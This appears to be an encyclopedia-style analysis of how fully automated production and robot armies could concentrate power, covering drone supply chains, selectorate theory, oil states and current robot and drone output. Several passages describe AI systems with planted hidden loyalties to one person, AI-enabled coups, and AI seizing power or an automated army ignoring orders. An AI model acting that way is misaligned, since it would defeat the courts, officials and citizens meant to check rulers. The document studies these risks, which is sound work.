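# Concentration of power through integrated autonomous production and military capacity

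## What is integrated autonomous production and military capacity?

Integrated autonomous production is a chain, controlled by one person, company or government, that turns raw material into finished products without human workers. It becomes military capacity when the products are weapons and machines also do the fighting. No such system exists today. Writers on AI and on security study the prospect because armed power has always depended on miners, machinists, engineers and soldiers. Whoever controlled such a system would no longer need them, and might therefore be able to dominate people who could no longer resist by refusing to work.

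Most versions of the idea presuppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, judged that current systems are not close to AGI, then asked what would happen to industry if they reached it. Much of the literature is conditional in this way. It mixes measured facts about today's factories with results from economic models and invented scenarios, and the three do not deserve equal trust.

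### One drone, traced back to the mine

A small military quadcopter has a frame, four motors, a battery, a flight controller, a camera and a radio. A worker can assemble these parts at a bench, but making them is harder.

A drone's frame is usually carbon fibre, which producers spin from a plastic called polyacrylonitrile. According to *The Drone Supply Chain War*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, only a few firms can make the aerospace grade, and they cannot raise output at short notice. Each small motor contains roughly 5 to 15 grams of neodymium-iron-boron magnet. A country that mines its own rare-earth ore must still separate the elements, alloy the metal, press and bake the powder, and magnetise the result to make these magnets. S&P Global puts China's share of rare-earth mining at about 60 per cent and its share of refining at 91 per cent. CSIS, citing the US Department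 of Commerce, puts its share of finished magnets at about 90 per cent.

Refining is also the bottleneck for batteries. A kilowatt-hour of capacity takes between half a kilogram and a kilogram of copper, aluminium and graphite, plus smaller amounts of lithium, nickel, cobalt or manganese. China processes about two thirds of the world's lithium. The bottleneck for the electronics is in the West, where a handful of plants make the gallium-nitride amplifiers and the infrared detectors. These plants need years to expand.

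Each of these steps requires machines such as furnaces, lathes, presses and chip-making equipment, which have supply chains of their own. Cutting tools wear out and bearings fail, so somebody has to replace them. Every step also uses electricity. The supply chain contains loops, since the magnet plant needs steel, the steel mill needs motors, and the motors need magnets. Economists record such loops in input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. The US tables that Binder uses cover 402 industries.

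The capacity also includes transport and command. A drone's parts cross several borders before assembly, and CSIS notes that the Pentagon often cannot see who supplies its suppliers. Once the drone is in the air, somebody has to decide where it flies and what it hits. Palladium's *War by Other Means* reports that most systems still need a constant link to an operator, that jamming has led both Russia and Ukraine to steer drones through fibre-optic cable, and that both have also fielded some fully autonomous drones. Steckler (2026) also describes AI in the headquarters software that commanders use to direct their forces. A controller with the whole capacity would run every stage, from mining the ore to ordering strikes.

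### Automation, closure and unified control

People who discuss "robot factories" tend to conflate three properties. Automation means that no human worker takes part. Closure is the share of a production system's inputs, including machines, chips and energy, that the system can make itself. Unified control means that one person or organisation decides what the whole system does.

A thought experiment by the mathematician John von Neumann illustrates automation with very little closure. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. Following a memory tape, the machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one the tape specifies, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts until it has built a copy of itself. It then copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on, all without human help. But as Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) point out in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*,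 the machine has very little closure because it is supplied with fairly sophisticated parts. The thought experiment also leaves open who writes the tape.

The world economy has only closure. It needs no outside suppliers, but it employs billions of people and nobody is in charge of it. A dictator's army has only unified control. On paper, one person gives all the orders, but human soldiers carry them out and can refuse. Other countries may also have built their weapons.

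An economy can also have two of the three properties without the third. The fully automated economy in Binder's model makes every input it needs, including its robot workers, but thousands of rival firms could own it. High-volume production requires none of the three. Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal* (2025) describes a Ukrainian industry of several hundred manufacturers and cites a deputy defence minister's figure of up to 200,000 first-person-view drones a month. People assemble the drones, the lithium, magnets and chips come from abroad, and no single owner controls the workshops.

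Closure is the least familiar of the three properties and the easiest to misjudge. In the NASA study that Freitas and Gilbreath edited, closure means that a system can supply itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques its operations require. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later engineering paper, divides this into closure of matter, of energy and of information, and adds that a factory with full closure must make all of its own components and every tool needed to make them.

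Expressing closure as a percentage can mislead, because a small gap may limit growth only mildly yet leave a system completely vulnerable to whoever controls a missing part. Suppose a factory system makes 95 per cent of its inputs and buys the other 5 per cent. If its suppliers could redirect their whole output to those purchases, the system could grow perhaps twentyfold before it ran short. Binder makes a similar argument about labour, that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more of them. But an embargo on those purchases could stop production. Snake Island Institute says Ukrainian production lines have stalled for lack of components that cost pennies.

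### Where the idea came from

Von Neumann contributed to both the engineering and the economics. His work on automata dealt with an old objection that a machine that copies itself must contain a full description of itself, which must contain a description of the description, and so on forever. His machine avoids this regress by using the tape that holds its description twice, first following it as instructions and then copying it without interpreting it. He later replaced the physical parts with a checkerboard in which each square can be in one of 29 states. He proved that a pattern on this board can compute anything a general computer can and build any machine describable in its own kind of parts, so it can also reproduce itself.

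The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output, given its production methods. It is the largest *g* for which some mix *x* satisfies *Bx* ≥ (1 + *g*)*Ax*, where *x* is the scale at which each production process runs, *Ax* is the inputs those processes use up in a year, and *Bx* is what they leave at the end of it. If the best mix leaves twice as much of everything as it used, *g* is 100 per cent and the doubling time, the time a stock or output takes to double, is one year. Real economies have grown far more slowly than this because they have been limited by the number of workers, which factories have never been able to produce.

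NASA's 1980 summer study in Santa Clara, California, proposed a more practical version of the automata, a 100-ton "seed" factory that would be landed on the Moon. The factory would use only local materials and known processing techniques to enlarge itself and eventually build duplicates, and people on Earth would reprogram it remotely. The study also described a procedure for finding gaps in closure and removing them one at a time, and Freitas (1981) quantified how much of its own material such a factory could supply. The aim was cheap industry in space, but whoever controlled the remote reprogramming would also have controlled the factory.

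In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that factories can already multiply machinery quickly, but extra machines are useless without extra workers, and workers multiply slowly. If factories could make substitutes for workers, this would no longer limit growth. Later writers call the result an industrial explosion, meaning rapid, compounding growth of physical output once machines can build the machines that replace workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher labels rough, argues that a whole set of factories would replicate collectively, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Contrary to a common picture, a single robot would probably never copy itself.

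The political strand is more recent. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead sufficient to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. The term covers a lead from any source, and in 2023 the researcher Carl Shulman described one possible source in two interviews with the podcaster Patel. He explained how AI could direct human workers to convert car plants to robot production, after which the robots would build more factories. In the second interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, he described how that industry could produce weapons and a largely automated army, which could one day ignore an order. Shulman was mostly worried about AI systems seizing power for themselves, but the same industry and army, if obedient, would serve a person seeking power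 just as well.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) addresses that second possibility and defines the danger in terms of who commands the machines. Sytsma's RAND Corporation report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models how a temporary lead in AGI might turn into economic dominance. Binder combined the two subjects in a short 2026 essay, deriving a growth rate from industrial data and then considering how growth at that rate would affect states that no longer need their citizens.

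### Three contests

Such capacity could affect the balance of power between a ruler and a population, between a company and a state, or between two countries. The relative importance of the three properties differs in each case.

Every ruler has a winning coalition, the people whose support the ruler needs to stay in power, and it normally includes those who command and staff the army. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of a state by one person or a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. Forethought attributes this possibility to singular loyalty, the property of AI systems that obey one person or small group above the law or the institution they serve. The threat within a state comes almost entirely from automation and unified control. Closure hardly matters, because a ruler who can import robots doesn't need to manufacture them. Rulers of oil-rich states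 already buy much of what they need from abroad, and Binder fears that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

A company that openly defied its own government would be in a weaker position, because the state can cut off its electricity, seize its plants and arrest its directors long before any private arsenal is ready. To succeed, the company would need high closure, great speed, or both. Forethought worries more that the head of an AI company could plant hidden loyalties in systems that the state later buys for its armed forces, which would not require the company to have any mines or weapons factories.

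In competition between countries, closure becomes important because rivals can embargo one another. Unified control matters less, because a country whose automated industry belongs to many competing firms can still outproduce its enemies. Binder notes that population would no longer limit military strength, and Shulman thought that a major power left out of the expansion would be "helpless" against one that had gone through it. Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world raises the possibility that the leading country might gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm.

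### The argument as a chain of claims

The full case that this capacity could concentrate power consists of six claims. Each could be false independently of the others, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Automation becomes feasible across the whole chain, including repair, construction and combat as well as assembly. Evidence against it would be a set of physical tasks that stay with people despite strong incentives to hand them over.
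2. Automated industry grows fast. The relevant evidence is the doubling time of robots, power plants and machine tools under realistic construction delays, which models now put at somewhere around a year or two.
3. Control is unified. Competing owners, several suppliers of military AI, or systems that put the law above their commander would all defeat this claim, even if the first two were true.
4. Human checks lapse. Officers, civil servants, workers and courts would have to lose the practical ability to refuse, and they would have to lose it before they used it.
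5. Rivals fail to respond in time. Much here turns on technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventor to others by trade, copying, study or theft. Fast diffusion would let others catch up, and a rival might also resort to sabotage or war while it still could.
6. The result endures. Writers call this lock-in, a state of affairs that has become extremely hard to change and could last for a very long time. A regime might win everything and still fall apart over a succession or a fault in its own machines.

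Each of the six claims can be likely while all six together are unlikely. As an illustration with invented figures, someone who gave each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should give all six together about 26 per cent; at 50 per cent each, the total is below 2 per cent. But few of the feared outcomes require all six claims to hold. A ruler who buys enough loyal machines to hold the capital does not need an industrial explosion, and foreign rivals may not intervene. A country that outgrows the others may keep its courts and elections throughout. Multiplying the probabilities of all six claims therefore estimates only the chance of the most extreme outcome, lasting control of the world by a single person or small group, and understates the chance that power becomes concentrated in some lesser way.

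## Why do rulers depend on soldiers and workers, and what if machines replaced them?

Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders and fund the state, and any of those people can refuse. An order to fire on a crowd passes from the ruler through generals and officers to the soldiers who have to pull the trigger. Clerks collect the taxes that pay the soldiers, and other people do the work that the state taxes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments have served their citizens tolerably well largely because they needed those citizens. They note that even a totalitarian state has to find people to staff its security forces.

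### What people can refuse

Soldiers are the most direct check on a ruler, because they can refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within a day. But a ruler can survive a few refusals if others will take the place of those who refuse. In Beijing two years earlier, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but other commanders obeyed and the army cleared the square.

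In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. They attribute part of the difference to defection, since police and soldiers are more likely to change sides when the crowd is large, unarmed and full of people like themselves. Campaigns that won such defections succeeded more often, though some of this may run the other way, because soldiers also desert a government that they can see is losing. Still, an army of machines that obeyed only its commander would have no ties to the protesters that could lead it to change sides.

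Workers can stop production. Mao said that power comes from the barrel of a gun. In an essay on drone warfare, Kingston (2025) adds that it also comes from the capacity to make the gun, and that strikes and walkouts have given ordinary people some say over what factories make. In late 1978, for example, striking oil workers in Iran brought exports almost to a halt, which cut off the Shah's main source of money in the weeks before he fled.

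Taxpayers also influence rulers, but more slowly. Most tax collection relies on people paying more or less willingly, because forcing everyone would cost too much. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive to their populations as they needed more money, labour and soldiers from them. The same need gave states a reason to build schools. On this account, autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan who invested in education to compete economically helped create the conditions for democracy two generations later.

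### The price of loyalty

Political scientists use selectorate theory to calculate this dependence. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) describes the winning coalition as part of a larger group, the selectorate, which is everyone who has a chance of joining the coalition. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for his successor was 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote and so nominally belonged to the selectorate, but the winning coalition was little more than the Republican Guard and Saddam's clan.

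Rulers can keep their supporters happy with private goods that only those supporters receive, such as cash, contracts or immunity from the law, or with public goods that benefit everybody, such as roads, courts and clean water. A ruler needs to give supporters just enough that they would not do better by defecting to a rival, as a speaker explains in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*.

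A simplified version of the model shows how much that is. Let *R* be the state's budget, *W* the number of supporters a ruler needs, and *S* the size of the selectorate. A challenger promises to divide the whole budget among *W* supporters, so each would get *R/W*. But the challenger will choose those supporters from the entire selectorate after taking power, so a defector has only a *W/S* chance of being among them. The expected gain from defecting is

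(*W/S*) × (*R/W*) = *R/S*.

The incumbent therefore has to pay each supporter slightly more than *R/S*, at a total cost of about *RW/S*. (The full theory also includes taxes, public goods and payments in later years.)

Suppose the budget is 10,000 units, the selectorate has 1,000 members, and the ruler needs the support of 100 of them. If each supporter costs 10 units, the coalition costs 1,000 and the ruler has 9,000 left to spend. If machines take over most of the policing, fighting and administration, so that the ruler needs only 5 supporters, the coalition costs 50 units at the same price per supporter.

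| Invented case | Supporters needed | Selectorate | Price of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human army and officials | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Machines that many people could run | 5 | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Machines that only ten people could run | 5 | 10 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The last row shows that having fewer supporters does not always make a ruler safer. If only ten engineers understand the machines, the ruler cannot easily replace any of them, so they can demand more in return for their work. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make the same point about monarchies and juntas, where the ruler's supporters and the pool of possible replacements are both small and loyalty is weak. A ruler would do best with machines that almost anyone could operate, or with AI systems that were loyal to the ruler alone and so needed no operators.

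The price of 10 units in the second row is also oversimplified. In the published theory, members of a small coalition usually each receive a larger share, because the ruler has fewer people to satisfy. But even if each of the five received ten times as much as before, they would cost 500 units in total, half the original bill.

The size of the coalition also affects everyone outside it. Suppose a ruler could spend 1,000 units on a water system worth 2 units to every citizen. Divided among 100 supporters, the same money is worth 10 units to each, so the ruler pays the supporters and the public goes without. The water system becomes the cheaper way to buy loyalty only when the coalition exceeds 500 people. If the coalition shrinks from 100 to 5, the incentive to bribe becomes much stronger, because each supporter would get 200 units.

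This logic is more convincing than the statistics its proponents collected for it. In a 2003 book, they reported that larger coalitions were associated with better health, literacy, growth and civil liberties, even after controlling for democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the book had not properly controlled for democracy. Coalition size and democracy have a correlation of about 0.8, and the book's method attributed everything they had in common to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone included democracy in the equations properly, 33 of the 70 published results either lost statistical significance or changed sign. The book's estimate that people live nearly 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest was more than four times too large.

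So it remains unclear whether the number of people a ruler needs matters much by itself, or whether elections, courts and a free press account for most of the effect. This matters for a democracy that automates its army and civil service but keeps its elections. On a strict reading of selectorate theory, voters who can still remove a leader remain part of the coalition even if machines replace its soldiers. On that reading, their position would worsen only if the leader could ignore election results.

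### Mass armies, votes and taxes

Historians and sociologists linked soldiers to political rights long before anyone modeled the link formally. Stanislav Andreski, a Polish-British sociologist, did so in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He thought that wealth gives people power only because something else protects it, and that the one basic form of power is the ability to compel others by violence. As History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) recounts, he concluded that those who control military force almost always form the top layer of society.

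Andreski's best-known concept is the military participation ratio, roughly the share of a population that serves in its armed forces. He argued that elites have to share wealth and rights with the people they arm when war requires many soldiers, and that inequality grows when a few well-equipped specialists can do the fighting. He supported this with cases ranging from ancient Greece and China to modern Europe, though comparing them was not a controlled test. In 1954 he was already worried that organised armies had gained such an advantage over unarmed civilians that subduing the world's population would be "fairly easy".

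John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth make a related argument about the vote in *Forged Through Fire*. They argue that rulers made concessions when they needed ordinary people to fight in very demanding wars, because those people could ask for something in return. Philosophers rarely persuaded rulers to give up power.

Taxation offers a better test because governments keep records of it. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage assembled inheritance tax rates from 1816 to 2000 to study why heavy taxes on inherited fortunes arrived so late. They tested whether these taxes came from poor people gaining the vote or from mass mobilisation for war. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much taxes changed in countries that experienced an event with how much they changed over the same years in countries that did not. This removes lasting differences between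 countries and trends that affected all of them. They found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation led to heavier inheritance taxes and little evidence that extending the vote did.

They favour an explanation based on fairness, that a state which conscripts poor men to fight should also make rich men contribute their money. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of their later book, supporters of progressive taxes lost ground as memories of the world wars faded. This fits the idea that people lose influence when the state stops needing them, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that voters stopped thinking the rich owed them anything.

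Mobilisation did not help everyone equally. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. This suggests that taxing the owners of automated industry later would be difficult, since they would have ample resources. The sociologist Yagil Levy uses the term "convertibility" for a group's ability to turn military service into civilian rights. Black Americans, for example, fought in both world wars, but many in the South could not vote freely until after 1965.

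The link between armies and democracy is weaker still. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany raised armies of millions without allowing free elections. Britain widened its franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884 while relying on a small volunteer army, and Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has been a democracy ever since. *Determinants of Military Conscription* (Asal, Conrad and Toronto, 2016) found that democracies are less likely than other states to draft their citizens. Former British colonies are especially unlikely to do so, which the paper traces to a precedent set during the English Civil War. *Drafting restraint* (Margulies) describes the evidence that conscription restrains leaders from going to war as inconclusive at best.

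A mass army is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for democracy. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and kept holding elections. But all the democracies with small armies still needed human workers, taxpayers, police and officials, so we can't learn from them what happens when a state no longer needs any of these people.

### Government without taxpayers

Oil-rich states come closest to having rulers who don't depend on workers. A government that sells oil can fund itself without taxing its citizens much. Political scientists call this a rentier state because its income comes from resource rents.

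In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He proposed that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, pays for security forces, and brings wealth without the changes in education and employment that usually accompany it.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the claim that oil makes governments more authoritarian. Oil states might have been autocratic before they found oil, so comparing countries with one another could wrongly attribute their autocracy to oil. In a 2011 paper they instead followed individual countries over long periods, going back into the nineteenth century where records allowed. They found that governments did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and in many of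 the tests became slightly less so. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen answered in 2014 that the long period hid the effect. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, so rulers had gained less from oil before then. Ross and Andersen found that the link between oil and autocracy reappeared in the years after nationalisation.

The resource curse is still disputed and is not an established law. Oil states also differ greatly from one another. Drago and Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two countries that each received slightly more than $8,000 per person in annual resource rents. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the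 president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers built welfare states where they faced a credible threat of revolt. If they are right, Omanis had leverage that did not depend on taxes, and a sufficiently capable automated police force could take that away too.

Norway is the hopeful example. It had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, and it put the proceeds into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Research that Drago and Laine cite suggests that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, which the essay contrasts, differ in too many ways to prove that institutions caused their different outcomes. That objection to the comparison is reasonable, but the wider pattern doesn't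 depend on those two countries.

Oil states are also an imperfect model for automated ones. Oil states still need soldiers, policemen and engineers, as the Shah discovered, so they may understate the effects of full automation. Oil runs out, which gives some rulers a reason to educate their people for another economy, and AI would not run out in that way. But a rent requires scarcity. If many companies sold equally good AI, competition might push its price down and leave no single owner or treasury with a windfall like oil's.

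### Extending the argument to AI

Drago and Laine use the oil comparison to predict that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will have little reason to invest in people, because schools, clinics and roads will no longer produce taxable workers. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member state of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, whereas oil supplied about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. A rich country whose budget came to depend on a few AI companies as Saudi Arabia's depends on oil would be well on its way to the resource curse. The argument is weak in assuming that governments fund schools mainly for the economic return, since many also fund them because parents vote.

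Kulveit and colleagues describe how citizens could lose power without anyone planning it. States that rely on human soldiers and officials may fall behind states that do not, so each has a reason to automate. Machines would replace citizens as sources of revenue, as members of the security forces, and eventually as the people who draft, interpret and apply the law. Government could seem to work well for a long time, with low crime, efficient services and regular elections, even as officials relied on AI to advise them on which laws to pass and citizens lost any practical way to object. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs.

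They worry about a dictator with a robot army, and also that human rulers might lose control to the systems those rulers rely on. But their argument about the state applies equally well to a ruler who stays in control.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites accept democracy when they fear revolt more than they fear what voters will do with their property. Industrialisation increased the first fear and reduced the second. Factories brought workers together in cities, where they could organise, and factory owners had less to fear from redistribution than landlords did because a factory is harder to divide up than an estate. Owners also gained from some of what voters wanted, such as public schools. Full automation could reverse these effects. A revolt would be less dangerous to owners, education would no longer make them richer, and a population living on transfers might demand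 far more redistribution than one that earned wages.

Voters might also become less willing to accept losing elections. Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, argues that democracy survives only when people accept that they may lose an election, and that their willingness to do so depends on what they stand to lose. When a family's whole income comes from the government, a lost election could threaten its livelihood.

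None of these arguments establishes how likely the outcome is. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad possibility, and thinks AI might equally produce abundance and unprecedented freedom. But states have existed for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for only perhaps two hundred. That record makes it hard to assume that democracy is the natural condition of a rich society, though it doesn't show that automation would end it.

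### Protection without leverage

Many people already live well without much economic leverage. Pensioners in rich democracies neither work nor fight, but they receive a large part of the public budget, and politicians are afraid to cut their benefits. They have votes and legal claims, and most younger people expect to draw pensions themselves. This is probably the best everyday evidence against the idea that governments look after only those whose labour they need. But it is limited, because pensioners are a minority in societies that depend on other people's work, and those workers are often their children.

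Binder estimates that every human could have the living standards of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation. A ruler might then be able to keep everyone comfortable at little cost. But he could still change his mind and stop providing for them, and their comfort would not give them any say over how he used his army.

The firms that make the machines may also disagree with one another or with the state. *Palladium* argues that robotic warfare is moving power from citizens to these firms. During the recent war with Iran, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over which subscription tier would control American drones, and the cost of each drone doubled. In the terms of the table above, SpaceX had become an expensive member of a small coalition. Rival firms could restrain a ruler much as barons once restrained kings. But *Palladium* sees little coordination among them so far, and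 barons did not generally bargain on behalf of peasants.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the idea that a society would slide into powerlessness without a fight. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, and they may start years before the technology arrives because they expect it. Workers who foresee losing the power to strike have good reason to strike while they can. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that the pressures reinforce one another, since companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. Jedlička is surely right that people will resist. Whether they succeed depends partly on whether they act before factories are fully automated, because after that a strike would not stop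 production.

Laws that people win while rulers still depend on them could survive after that dependence ends, much as Norway's democratic institutions survived the discovery of oil. But someone has to carry out those laws. When a court orders a government to pay a pension or release a prisoner, human officials normally comply, and a ruler who wants to defy the court has to persuade them not to. If machines did the officials' jobs, the outcome would depend on whether the machines had instructions to obey the court or the ruler.

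## How much of weapons production and fighting is automated today?

No state can yet make weapons without workers or fight without soldiers. Machines do most of the work at some stages of weapons production, such as cutting metal and processing silicon wafers, and hardly any at others, such as repair. Armies now use millions of drones, but people build them, launch them and usually steer them.

### Counting the robots

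Factories had 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, including 354,000 in China, almost 38,500 in the United States and about 36,200 in Japan.

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) uses a definition of industrial robot that covers any reprogrammable, automatically controlled arm that moves in three or more axes, so even an arm that repeats the same weld all day counts. Of the new robots, 59 per cent handle materials or tend other machines and 16 per cent weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. People still greatly outnumber robots. Western Europe had 267 robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, or one for every 37 people,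 and Asia had 131 (Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*).

A production chain that had to make its own machines would depend heavily on the metal and machinery industry. In China, that industry installed 78,700 robots in 2025, 44 per cent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026). Chinese firms supplied 55 per cent of the robots China installed across all industries in 2025, down from 57 per cent in 2024, so the country became slightly more dependent on foreign robots.

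Humanoid robots could in principle take over jobs in buildings and vehicles designed for people. Estimates of how many were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 vary widely. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 (reported in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), Counterpoint Research (2026) more than 22,000, and IDC nearly 25,000 (reported in Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1*, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone (reported in Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Differences this large suggest that the counts don't all cover the same machines.

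Few of these humanoids are used in manufacturing. Counterpoint found that 13 per cent went to manufacturing and more than 60 per cent to entertainment, research and the production of training data. That 13 per cent is about 2,900 robots in six months, during which factories probably installed around 300,000 ordinary industrial robots. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up over 70 per cent of shipments, but the commercial category may include robots rented out for stage shows. IDC (2026) found more than 85 per cent of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Humanoids remain expensive, fragile and dependent on tidy surroundings, according to Fortune (2026), and many of the 2025 orders in China came from state-owned companies.

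### From the mine to the loading dock

Mining companies in Western Australia have used driverless haul trucks for more than a decade. Rio Tinto supervises its fleet from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres from the pits. The trucks suit automation because they repeat fixed routes on private roads. Crews still place the explosives, change the tyres and repair the engines. Refineries run continuously while a few operators watch from a control room. Separating rare earths can take hundreds of successive mixing and settling tanks, and technicians have to sample the liquids, clear blockages and rebuild the pumps.

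Chip plants are more automated. Carriers on overhead rails bring sealed boxes of wafers to each machine, and normally nobody touches a wafer. Yet TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024. Many are engineers and technicians who adjust the processes and keep the equipment working.

Some companies advertise factories that can run with the lights off. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to make other robots since 2001, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. This is probably the closest thing in operation to machines that reproduce. But FANUC's staff design the robots, maintain the equipment and deal with faults, and outside suppliers provide materials such as steel and chips. In 2012, the *New York Times* visited a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands where 128 robot arms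 did the assembly. Several dozen people, about a tenth as many as at a sister plant in China, still worked each shift, supervising the robots and checking the product.

Assembly becomes harder to automate when parts bend or designs change. Robots weld car bodies, but people fit most of the wiring, seats and trim. Small drones are full of wires. Their designs may also last only weeks in wartime, so a specialised robot line could be obsolete before it paid for itself. Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

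Repair is the least automated stage, because faults differ and often occur in awkward places. *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a RUSI guest commentary by Andreas Urbanski, cites a Stanford count in which AI robots failed nine out of ten everyday tasks. Transport is partly automated. Manufacturers shipped about 117,000 professional robots for transport and logistics in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but drivers and ships' crews still move nearly all freight between sites.

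### Drone production in Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine is the best available evidence of how far a country can mass-produce uncrewed weapons, though almost every figure comes from a government at war. Many of the weapons produced are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies using video from the drone's camera.

In January 2026, Ukraine's security council said that more than 160 companies could together make over 8 million FPV drones a year (*Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year*, 2026). That figure is capacity, and actual output depends on orders. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* cites independent analysts who estimate that Ukraine made about 4 million drones of all kinds in 2025 and could make 5 or 6 million in 2026. The defence ministry announced in October that deliveries to its procurement agency had risen almost 3.7-fold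 in a year. The headline of Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) describes this as growth in production, but the agency may have bought a larger share of what factories were already making.

Estimates of Russian output are less reliable. Ukraine's defence ministry says Russia plans to build more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, according to 24tv.ua's *Россия планирует произвести более 7 миллионов FPV-дронов за год* (2026). That is 3 million more than in 2025, which implies about 4 million that year. TechRadar cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year.

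Russia's long-range Geran drones, which derive from the Iranian Shahed, come mainly from a large complex at Alabuga in Tatarstan. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 3,000 of the two newest models a month, though El Español's *Rusia fabrica 3.000 drones Geran-4 y Geran-5 al mes* (2026) describes the figure as unverified. Alabuga depends on many workers. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that it had recruited about 200 young African women to assemble drones alongside Russian vocational students. It also depends on China for parts, including the jet engine in an earlier model. *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Russia has nevertheless added five production halls there.

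Russia's attempt to make its own carbon fibre shows how difficult closure is. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents from the state nuclear company Rosatom about a plant expansion at Alabuga that would add 500 tonnes of fibre a year by 2029. David Albright, who founded a US security institute, calculated that this would be enough for about 28,000 airframes. *Nga có thể tăng gần 80% sản lượng UAV tự sát Geran* (Báo Mới) compares that with current output of 36,000 drones a year and calculates a 78 per cent increase, but cautions that fibre alone does not make a finished drone. The 36,000 figure may also be too low, since it equals twelve months' output of the new jet-powered models alone.

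The plant's expansion would also require about 1,000 tonnes a year of the raw plastic, polyacrylonitrile, because roughly half the plastic's weight burns off during processing. China supplied Russia with 46 tonnes of it early in the year, according to UNIAN's *Россия прячет производство "Шахедов" под землей из-за ударов Украины*. Unless Russia can make the plastic too, it will have to import that instead of the fibre.

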